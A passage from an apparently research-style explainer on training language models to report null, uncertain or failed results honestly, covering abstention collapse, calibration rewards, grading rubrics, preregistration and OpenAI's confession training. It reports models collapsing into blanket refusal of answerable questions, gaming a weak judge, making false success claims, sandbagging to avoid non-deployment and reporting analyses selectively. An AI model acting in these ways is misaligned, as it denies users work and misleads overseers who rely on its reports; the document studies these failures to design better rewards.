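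More worryingly, a model may stop answering questions it can already answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Let P be the model's probability of answering. A small change in the model's raw score for answering changes P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Training therefore does very little to make a model that rarely answers start again, even on questions where answering would earn more reward.

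Che and colleagues show that the KL penalty's pull on the decision to answer contains the same factor, so it shrinks at the same rate. The penalty therefore can't be relied on to return the model to its earlier behavior.

The proof requires that answering every question loses reward on average, that the model chooses during training whether to abstain, and that it makes this choice for different questions using a shared, limited signal. The last condition lets losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, at a rate of roughly 1/t after t units of training, so a developer watching only the reward curve would think training was going well.

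Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer and that were not used in training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed low for about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

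To reconcile these results with TruthRL's success, Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training questions were probably easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering didn't lose reward on average. The figures from Wei and colleagues fit this explanation in one case, where the untrained Llama model, given documents, scored slightly above zero on CRAG.

Further support comes from two groups that tested TruthRL's reward on Qwen2.5-7B. The model trained by Wei and colleagues abstained on about 52% of Natural Questions when it had no documents. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on Natural Questions, where it started with 23% right and 44.5% wrong and ended up abstaining on 83% and getting only 12% right. Other differences in training could explain part of this gap, but the same reward evidently gives very different results when a model starts out wrong more often than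 right.

Che and colleagues built their training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which ordinary assistants don't have to do. However, the search agent and the models trained by Gao and colleagues moved towards blanket refusal even without that restriction.

A research assistant's first experiments may fail often, so if a developer penalises wrong conclusions heavily from the start, the assistant could learn to call every dataset inconclusive, including the one from the 400-patient trial. Checking how often it abstains on questions it can answer would reveal this, but the average reward might not.

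### Putting the threshold in the prompt

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty that a developer chose. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. If that answer were correct instead, its advantage would be +2.65. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, the model learns a confidence threshold of 0.5, regardless of the threshold the developer intended.

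This helps explain why models had trouble learning to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, an approach Kalai and colleagues proposed. In an earlier attempt to train this behaviour, the model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, got the same failure, and found that most groups contained only one or two different reward values. A group with one value provides no signal, and in a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the penalty.

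Their method, RLEC, still subtracts the group's average but leaves out the division. Without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty t / (1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Scaling the rewards together doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

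A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on thresholds between 0 and 0.9 abstained more often when the prompt set a higher threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the model's answers rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can evidently learn to be more or less cautious on request. But 81% is short of the 90% that the highest threshold required, so a doctor couldn't take the threshold literally.

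A developer can instead leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning consistently improved results, though each run used only 504 training questions. They had more success with a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judged whether each answer was right. Compared with the original model's own calibrated judgment, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

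The selector, trained on TriviaQA questions, still beat the original model's judgment on a different set, NQ-Open, but scored worse than abstaining on every question. A selector trained on trivia would probably be even less reliable on clinical data.

### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of choosing whether to answer, a model can always answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the stated confidence is q, the reward is

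correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. The table shows the reward for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
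| 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Under RLCR, stating a confidence of 1 gives the same rewards as answering under TruthRL, and stating 0 gives the same reward as abstaining. The model can also state any confidence in between. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. PPO-C lacks this property.

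The RLCR reward can also be derived from the threshold rewards. Suppose the model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and earns 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaging this reward over all values of t between 0 and 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, and the user can choose one later.

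RLCR's reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

With some other proper scoring rules, a deliberately wrong answer can be the best choice. Damani and colleagues show this for the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 50%, would earn 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19, on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence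 rewards on practical datasets when the reward allows it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

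| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar datasets, while RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error. RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy, whereas training with the three-level rewards often led to far fewer correct answers.

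A model can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. If it stated 62% confidence every time and was right 62% of the time, its calibration error would be zero. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69 on this measure, compared with 0.5 for chance. This is useful, but many wrong answers still got higher confidence than right ones.

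*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a later attempt to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward. After 437 steps, the model still stated about 92% confidence on average, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune this training, and they got much better calibration by fine-tuning the model on examples instead.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually produces. If every response in a group states a confidence between 90% and 95%, the model gets no signal that 60% would have earned a higher reward. Granite had the same problem when it never abstained on maths questions. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve on RLCR by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

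Che and colleagues recommend training confidence this way, but with more weight on correctness than RLCR gives it, and applying a threshold only when people use the model. Because the model always answers during training, it can't learn to refuse every question. With RLCR's weighting, raising the chance of success on a hard question from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the reward of a model that reports its confidence accurately, which gives little incentive to improve. Doubling the weight on correctness raises that gain to 0.11.

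With the double weight, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. But the researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have stated the same confidence in words.

### A null result is an answer

Three-level rewards give a model credit for abstaining, but the correct report on the 400-patient trial, "The new dose has no useful advantage", is an answer. It should earn 1, and "I don't know" should earn less. A judge might mistake the report for an abstention even when the reference answer says the same thing. Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate abstentions from answers, partly by matching patterns in the wording. In an earlier check, a judge of this kind matched human labels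 82.3% of the time.

Rewarding abstention creates a different problem when a result is ambiguous, because it gives an assistant no reason to keep doing the analysis. An assistant could calculate the interval for the 20-patient trial and explain how many more patients would settle the question, or it could write "I don't know" without opening the file. It would earn the same abstention reward either way. Zhang and colleagues warn about this kind of "lazy refusal" in search agents, because refusing takes much less effort than searching.

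Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, reward a model for stopping early. Their method ends the model's reasoning when its estimated chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining. One small model got only 16% of hard maths problems right, but with this method it finished a tenth of them and got 64% of those right. Stopping early saves computing time on maths, but if a developer counted only positive findings as successes, the same rule would stop an analysis just as a null result began to emerge.

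Stated confidence can convey more of what a trial found. Suppose the assistant reports that the new dose does not lower pressure by a useful 5 mmHg more than the standard dose. With no other evidence, that claim is more than 99.9% likely to be true given the 400-patient trial and about 83% likely given the 20-patient trial. RLCR would reward the assistant for stating those two figures, which distinguish the precise null result from the imprecise one. It would not give extra reward for explaining that the smaller trial had too few patients.

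RLCR also requires knowing whether the claim is true, and nobody knows that for a new trial. In the HotpotQA training, the reference answer stayed the same even when the evidence for it was missing. The model could learn to guess with low confidence, but it received no reward for pointing out that a paragraph was missing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confidence a model states for each sentence with how consistently it says the same thing when it answers repeatedly. A developer could make that comparison for a trial whose true result is unknown, although the paper's full reward also includes correctness. But consistency isn't evidence that a claim is right. A model that always read "no significant difference" as proof that two doses were equally good would score perfectly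 on this comparison if it said so confidently. To catch that error, a developer needs tasks with a known correct answer, including some where that answer is null.

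## Grading criteria that penalise or credit a null result

Developers often grade responses against a rubric when no answer key exists or when a good report has to do more than give the right answer. Depending on the rubric's criteria, a null report can get full marks or almost none, regardless of how human raters feel about null results.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, showed how to train a model on such grades. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label for its importance. "Essential" criteria had a weight of 1, "Important" ones 0.7 and "Optional" ones 0.3. An AI judge checked each criterion, and the response earned

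reward = weight of the criteria it passed / weight of all the criteria

The researchers used these rewards in GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another version, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. That version did best overall, but a judge's dislike of hedges can affect the score more, because the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

It matters who writes the criteria and what information they have. On a set of 1,000 clinical conversations, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it hadn't. In the main experiments, using a fixed list of general criteria for every question also did worse than writing criteria for each question. Without an analysis of the doctor's trial showing that the right answer is "no useful advantage", a rubric writer may produce criteria that assume one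 dose is better.

### Kimi K2's rule against hedging

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, published part of its rubric in *Kimi K2* (2025). During reinforcement learning, K2 used the rubric to judge its own answers to open-ended requests, while programs checked its answers to tasks with verifiable solutions. One core criterion favours succinct responses and, when the user expects a choice, "a single, well-defined answer".

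Moonshot's researchers write that they also penalise self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges, such as "I might be wrong". They accept that such phrases can express real humility, but say graders often treat them as uninformative or performative. The rules printed in the same appendix cover only praise for the user and sentences that explain why the response is good, not hedging.

The K2 paper acknowledges that its rubric "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when a question is ambiguous, so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. The paper describes this as a potential side effect and doesn't quantify it. K2 did well on tests of faithfulness to a source, with a hallucination rate of 1.1% on one summarisation test, but those tests check whether statements match a document, not whether a model sounds surer than its evidence allows.

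The rubric is probably harder on ambiguous results than on null ones. A null result such as "The new dose has no useful advantage" is a single, well-defined answer without a hedge, and adding a confidence interval doesn't add a disclaimer. An ambiguous result such as "These data fit both a useful benefit and no benefit" doesn't choose between the answers, so it may lose credit even though it is correct. A preference for short answers could also discourage the sentence explaining what the trial could detect. Because that sentence explains why the reader can trust the finding, a careless judge might mistake it for the self-justification that Moonshot penalises.

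Moonshot's researchers wrote that later versions of the rubric might handle calibrated uncertainty more carefully, but it isn't clear that they did. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes AI judges that grade chat, coding and search agents, with several alternative rubrics so that a model can't easily exploit any one of them. The judges' listed values include helpfulness, "response readiness", relevance and an appropriate level of detail, but not honesty about uncertainty.

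The launch post for Kimi K3 doesn't discuss rubrics. Kimi (2026) warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions for users when their intent is ambiguous. The company attributes this behaviour to its emphasis on long, difficult tasks, so the warning isn't evidence that the hedging rule is still in use.

### Why Rubricon removes credit for "I don't know"

Software that writes rubrics can also have a rule against rewarding uncertainty. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a pipeline that writes and edits rubrics without human labels. A language model reads a task and some responses from a strong model, then drafts five rubrics. Another model judges how often responses from a strong and a weak model pass each criterion, which gives

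edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

The pipeline keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria for anything important that the draft missed. It then removes criteria that seem to reward the wrong thing.

An AI assessor makes some of these removals. Its instructions are to flag any criterion that rewards saying "I don't know" or "data unavailable" over making reasonable assumptions and producing a usable analysis. One example of a bad criterion is "Labels any assumed values as assumptions". The suggested replacement requires the response to state the assumed value and use it consistently in the calculation.

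The designers sensibly want to remove criteria that an evasive answer could meet but a serious attempt might not. A model could answer only "The data are unavailable" and pass the criterion "Does not fabricate data" without doing any of the work, and it would soon learn to do so in training.

For the 20-patient trial, however, the assessor might flag the most important criterion a rubric could contain, "States that the data cannot settle the question". The assessor's instructions exempt criteria that test specific numerical results, so a more demanding version is more likely to be kept. It could read, "Gives a 95% interval of about −9 to +10 mmHg and states that this includes both no benefit and a useful one", which an assistant can't satisfy by giving up.

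Other steps in the pipeline protect honest answers. Before adding a criterion that demands a specific number or quotation, the pipeline must check that the response could get it from the task, ordinary reasoning or common knowledge. If it couldn't, the pipeline should drop the criterion or reword it so that pointing out the gap also passes. Otherwise, according to the instructions, a judge will "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap". If the doctor forgot to attach the trial data, this step should prevent a rubric from demanding the result.

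Tkachenko and colleagues' pipeline could also remove criteria that reward honesty, because it drops any criterion with an edge below −0.10. They expect the stronger model's responses to be better, but those responses aren't always more honest. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of failed tool calls, Llama 3.1 8B avoided false success claims in 94% of its responses, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 in only 66%. With pass rates like these, a criterion against false success claims would have an edge of −0.28 (0.66 − 0.94), and the pipeline would remove it.

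A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than one trained on rubrics from the best alternative generator. The rubrics' rankings of responses also agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% more than the best alternative's did. Neither figure isolates the effect of removing credit for "I don't know", so the model may have become more useful, more prone to overclaiming, or both.

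### Two rubrics for one trial

Suppose the doctor asks, "Which dose works better, and which should I prescribe?" One of Rubricon's steps lists everything the user explicitly asked for and adds a criterion for any request not already covered. Applied mechanically, that step could produce something like Rubric A below, which assumes that one dose works better. Rubric B instead requires a conclusion that the data support. Both use Rubricon's weights of 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major and 1 for minor.

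The assistant might write either of two reports on the 400-patient trial:

- **Null report:** "The new dose has no useful advantage. It lowered pressure by 0.4 mmHg more (95% interval −1.7 to +2.5), and the trial could reliably detect a difference of 3 mmHg."
- **Unsupported claim:** "The new dose works better, so prescribe it. It lowered pressure by 0.4 mmHg more (95% interval −1.7 to +2.5)."

| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Null report | Unsupported claim |
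|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names the better dose | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | Recommends a dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | Gives the measured difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | Has a clear format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A** | **Total** | **12** | **4** | **12** |
| B | Draws a conclusion that follows from the data | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | Gives the effect with its interval | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | States the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
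| B | Has a clear format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | **Total** | **12** | **12** | **4** |

The null report could gain 3 points under Rubric A by recommending the standard dose, but it would still lose, 7 points to 12.

Reducing the weight of "Names the better dose" may not help if the developer uses GRPO. Suppose a group contains four null reports and four unsupported claims. Under Rubric A, each null report gets an advantage of −1 and each unsupported claim gets +1. The advantages would be the same if the null reports had lost only one point, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group's average without dividing, so a smaller weight would reduce the penalty.

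Rubric B requires the judge to tell whether a conclusion follows from the trial data. Rubricon's judge couldn't do this because it sees only a response and one criterion, without the original task. The rubric writer would have to put the right conclusion into the criterion, as in "States that the new dose has no advantage as large as 5 mmHg". If the writer misread the data, every correct report would lose 5 points.

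A null report with no numbers can also do fairly well under Rubric B. "The new dose has no useful advantage" would get 6 points out of 12 for its conclusion and format, 2 more than the unsupported claim gets, though the assistant could have guessed that conclusion without opening the file. The developer could combine the conclusion and the interval into one criterion worth 8 points, which would leave this report with 1. Tkachenko and colleagues generally want each criterion to test one thing, but they allow a criterion to combine two parts when neither is much use alone, such as a latitude and a longitude.

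Their pipeline includes a good way to look for such loopholes. A model writes the weakest plausible response that still passes every criterion, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists its flaws. The pipeline turns the valid complaints into new criteria. A developer could use the same method to find the least thorough null report that earns full marks.

Better criteria for the report don't help if an agent designs a weak experiment. An agent that could have tested 400 patients per dose might test 20, report the wide interval, admit that it could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 mmHg, and correctly conclude that the data are inconclusive. It would get 12 out of 12 under Rubric B. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also drew negative conclusions from weak tests, with days of their budget left. To discourage weak experiments, a developer has to grade the experiment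 as well as the report.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

Scientific journals already have a format that avoids penalising null results, called the Registered Report. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned sample size before they collect the data, and reviewers can ask for a larger sample or better measurements. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data.

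The Registered Reports format seems to help. In Scheel and colleagues' (2021) comparison of psychology papers, Registered Reports had positive results less than half as often as ordinary papers.

A developer could train a research agent in a similar way by giving it much of its reward for the plan, before it runs anything. The agent would need about 140 patients per dose to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5 mmHg difference between the doses. A plan for 20 per dose would lose credit even if the result was positive.

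If the rest of the reward also ignored the direction of the result, the agent would gain nothing by claiming a benefit, but nothing by carrying out the plan carefully either. It could write an excellent plan, do the analysis badly and report no difference without losing any reward.

A positive control can catch a null result caused by a bug or a small sample. The developer adds a known effect to a copy of the data and checks whether the agent's analysis finds it. In a trial with 400 patients per dose and no true difference, a sound analysis would detect an added difference of 5 mmHg in blood pressure more than 99% of the time. With 20 patients per dose, it would do so less than a fifth of the time. If the analysis misses the added effect, the agent shouldn't get credit for a null result.

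### Hiding the outcome from an AI judge

In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a judge that wasn't shown whether an agent had succeeded, so it couldn't simply mark every successful run as well conducted. They were improving the agent's harness, the set of prompts, tools and memory around the language model. Their system looks for recurring faults in failed runs and writes criteria that describe them. The judge then reads the record of each run and marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable.

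Even if a judge weren't told whether the agent succeeded, it would see the null result in the full record of the dose analysis and might mark it down. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the estimates and the conclusion, leaving the plan, the code and the sample size. Another judge could check afterwards whether the conclusion matched the estimates.

Chen and colleagues use the outcome again later in the process, when they prioritise criteria that distinguish successful runs from failed ones and filter out new criteria that don't identify violations in failed runs. This filter would discard the criterion "Reports a failed attempt honestly" if the agent did so in every failed run, because there would be no violations to identify. A developer who wanted to preserve honest reporting would have to exempt such criteria from the filter.

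With one Qwen model, the improved harness raised the average score on unseen tasks from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best alternative method. These scores measure task success, so they don't show whether the agent's reports became more honest. The researchers changed only the harness, not the model's weights, so the experiment also doesn't show what outcome-blind grading would do as a training reward.

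### Preregistering an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration requires researchers to commit to an analysis before they see the results, usually by filing a dated plan. Unlike a Registered Report, it doesn't guarantee publication. Its main purpose is to prevent p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one produces a significant result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that ordinary preregistration offers little protection when a language model labels or generates the data. A researcher can try many prompts on a released model and file the plan only after finding one that gives the desired result. They propose that researchers commit to running the analysis on the first suitable model released after the plan is filed.

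They tested this on two questions where they knew there was no effect. One asked how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was none, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. The other used food diaries from two consecutive days and asked how often people ate fewer calories on the second day. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the true figure was about 50%.

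Thomas and colleagues tried 11 ways of prompting and running 20 models from four companies. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. A setup that produced a false effect in one model didn't do so in the next one released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also preregistered their own experiment. Seven setups had produced a false effect in the previous model, and six of them failed to do so in the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20.

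The result for the diaries may be partly luck. A model that flipped a coin for each of the 100 pairs of days would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and the next such model would miss that threshold 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% in the experiment. Models that read the diaries should vary less than coin flips, and the researchers also report results for other thresholds. The reviews are better evidence, because a model that can recognise human writing has little reason to label even 3% of them as AI-written.

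A researcher can still preregister a test that is too weak to find anything, but preregistration puts the sample size on record, so a reviewer can object before the results arrive. Thomas and colleagues also checked that their procedure could still detect true effects, and found its power similar to that of repeating the measurement with the same model.

Their preregistration template also requires researchers to define an invalid output in advance and set the rate of invalid outputs at which they will abandon a model. A research agent that had to define a failed run beforehand would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome null result as a technical fault or to present a crash as evidence of no effect.

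A training environment could enforce a preregistered plan by releasing the data only after the agent had filed the plan. A grader could then deduct credit for any change that the final report didn't disclose. This would also discourage the selective reporting seen in InnovationEval, where agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best. Thomas and colleagues used preregistration to check analyses, not to reward a model during training.

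### Training tasks with a null answer

When a developer can work out what the data support, a program can check the conclusion directly. Suppose the question is whether the new dose lowers pressure by at least 5 mmHg more than the standard dose. The program calculates the 95% interval for the difference. The right answer is "no" if the whole interval is below 5, "yes" if the whole interval is above 5, and "cannot be determined" if the interval includes 5.

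| Patients per dose | Measured advantage (mmHg) | 95% interval | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4 | −1.7 to +2.5 | No |
| 400 | 8 | +5.9 to +10.1 | Yes |
| 400 | 5 | +2.9 to +7.1 | Cannot be determined |
| 20 | −10 | −19.6 to −0.4 | No |
| 20 | 20 | +10.4 to +29.6 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.4 | −9.2 to +10.0 | Cannot be determined |

The answer key is based on the interval, even when the developer simulated the data and knows the true effect. Otherwise, a 20-patient trial simulated with no true difference would have "no" as its answer, and training would reward the model for presenting an ambiguous result as a null one.

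If each answer is right for a third of the tasks, a model that always calls the evidence inconclusive, or always reports no useful advantage, gets only a third of them right. The table includes all three answers for both trial sizes because a model could otherwise learn to write "cannot be determined" whenever it saw a small sample. The developer would also have to vary other clues, such as the wording of the question and how much the doctor hopes for a benefit.

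Real data can make these tasks more convincing. A developer can take a completed trial and randomly shuffle the dose labels, which removes any systematic difference between the groups. Adding 8 mmHg to the fall in one group's blood pressure readings then creates a matching task with a real effect. The diaries and peer reviews that Thomas and colleagues used would also work as training tasks, but only alongside similar tasks where an effect exists, because a model could otherwise get both questions right by always reporting no effect.

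Song and colleagues trained models on a simpler task in this family, using maths problems that they altered so that "I don't know" was the correct answer. A three-way answer about a trial is more informative because it separates evidence of no useful effect from a lack of evidence. The program still wouldn't grade the rest of the report, including the interval and what the trial could have detected. Feng and colleagues found that sentences that don't affect the reward can become more or less common by chance during training. A developer who wants that information in every report should therefore grade it too, perhaps with the last three criteria of Rubric B.

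This check works because the doctor has said that 5 mmHg is the smallest useful difference. In more open-ended research, the agent often has to decide how large an effect would matter. If it can choose that threshold after seeing the data, it can report almost any ambiguous result as null by claiming that only a very large effect would have been useful. The agent should therefore have to state the threshold in its plan, and a grader should judge whether the threshold is reasonable before the agent sees the results.

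## A separate report rewarded only for honesty

The rewards described so far score an admission of failure as part of the answer, so it is weighed against everything else that makes an answer attractive. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried scoring the admission and the answer separately. The model answers as usual and then, on request, writes a confession, which reports how well the answer followed its instructions and is rewarded only for honesty.

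### Two outputs and two rewards

The main answer is scored as usual, on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and so on. A system message from the developer then asks for a confession, in which the model must list every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score applies only to the confession, so an admission doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confession training replaced ordinary training on the task 25% of the time.

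Suppose the doctor's assistant tries to compare the two doses, but its code crashes on the second group's file. The assistant nevertheless writes, "The new dose lowered pressure by 6 mmHg more." The reward model for answers can't see the crash. It gives this claim 0.9 and would have given an honest failure disclosure 0.3. Asked for a confession, the assistant writes, "Objective: compare the two doses. Did not comply. The second file never opened, so the 6 mmHg figure has no data behind it." If the confession's judge gives 1 for an accurate report and 0 for a false one that it catches, the rewards are:

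| Main answer | Confession | Answer's reward | Confession's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success claim | Admits that the file never opened | 0.9 | 1 |
| False success claim | Says the comparison went as planned | 0.9 | 0 |
| Failure disclosure | Confirms that there was no comparison | 0.3 | 1 |

Once the assistant has made the false claim, admitting it in the separate report gains a point and loses nothing. With only one reward, the assistant would have had to put the admission in the answer and lose 0.6. But the false claim still scores 0.6 higher than the disclosure, so training continues to reinforce it.

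A confession earns its own reward, so it should also be less prone to the drift that Feng and colleagues saw in unrewarded failure reports.

### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed to

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, its reasoning model at the time, and tested it on tasks unlike those in training. It designed the tests to provoke hallucinations, failures to follow instructions, reward hacking and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

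That figure is a share of all cases, so its meaning depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved half the time, it hid about 9% of its violations, but if it misbehaved a tenth of the time, it hid 44%.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, reports that across five evaluations the model hallucinated and admitted it 39.2% of the time, and hallucinated without admitting it 2.9% of the time. It therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to a hallucination it hadn't produced. This was about a fifth of the cases without a hallucination. Both calculated rates are approximate because the four outcomes in the article add up to only 95.3%. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the full set of 12 evaluations.

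False confessions could be a problem for null results. If a fifth of sound reports came with an admission of error, a doctor might start ignoring the admissions or distrusting the reports. False confession rates varied between models in *Did you lie?* (2026), which put some *AuditBench* questions about specific bad habits to models that nobody had trained to have those habits. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of the habits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since an ordinary model can invent citations without special training.

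An untrained model may also confess when asked, so a high confession rate doesn't show how much the training contributed. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference, since most of its confessions were already correct. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less often wrote that it was unsure whether the behaviour had happened.

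The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. On this test, the model appeared to confess less after training. Barak and colleagues read the transcripts and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the threshold. An admission without a motive would still be useful in a research report, since a reader who learns that an assistant ran ten analyses and reported the best one doesn't need to know why.

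### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

The confession's judge is also a model that can be fooled. Barak and colleagues argue that training will still usually produce honest confessions rather than ones that only look honest, because an honest confession is the easiest way to earn the reward.

They give the example of a programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, the model still does better by confessing honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time. That should be achievable even when the programming task is very hard, because a model that has cheated can point to the line where it did so. The judge then has to check only that line, instead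 of searching the whole program for faults.

OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model had to write texts with sentences of prescribed lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. In one confession, it reported that a sentence it had labelled "(12)" did not appear to have 12 words.

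This is good evidence for the argument, but it comes from a task where a fault is very easy to check once someone has pointed it out. The argument fails when a false confession is as hard to check as the original answer.

Suppose an assistant tries 20 ways of analysing the doctor's trial and reports only the one that favours the new dose. The confession's judge sees the final report but not the other 19 analyses. If the confession leaves them out, the judge notices something wrong only 2% of the time. If the confession explains them, the judge misunderstands and marks it as inaccurate 10% of the time. Leaving them out earns an average of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for admitting them, so training favours the omission. The assistant could make the confession look more candid by admitting to something trivial, such as rounding a number badly.

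Giving the judge the execution logs would change these odds. A developer could also plant faults in the training tasks, for example by making the second group's file a copy of the first, and require the confession to mention them. Each confession could then be checked against the known faults. This might teach the model to be honest in general, or only to confess the kinds of fault that developers plant.

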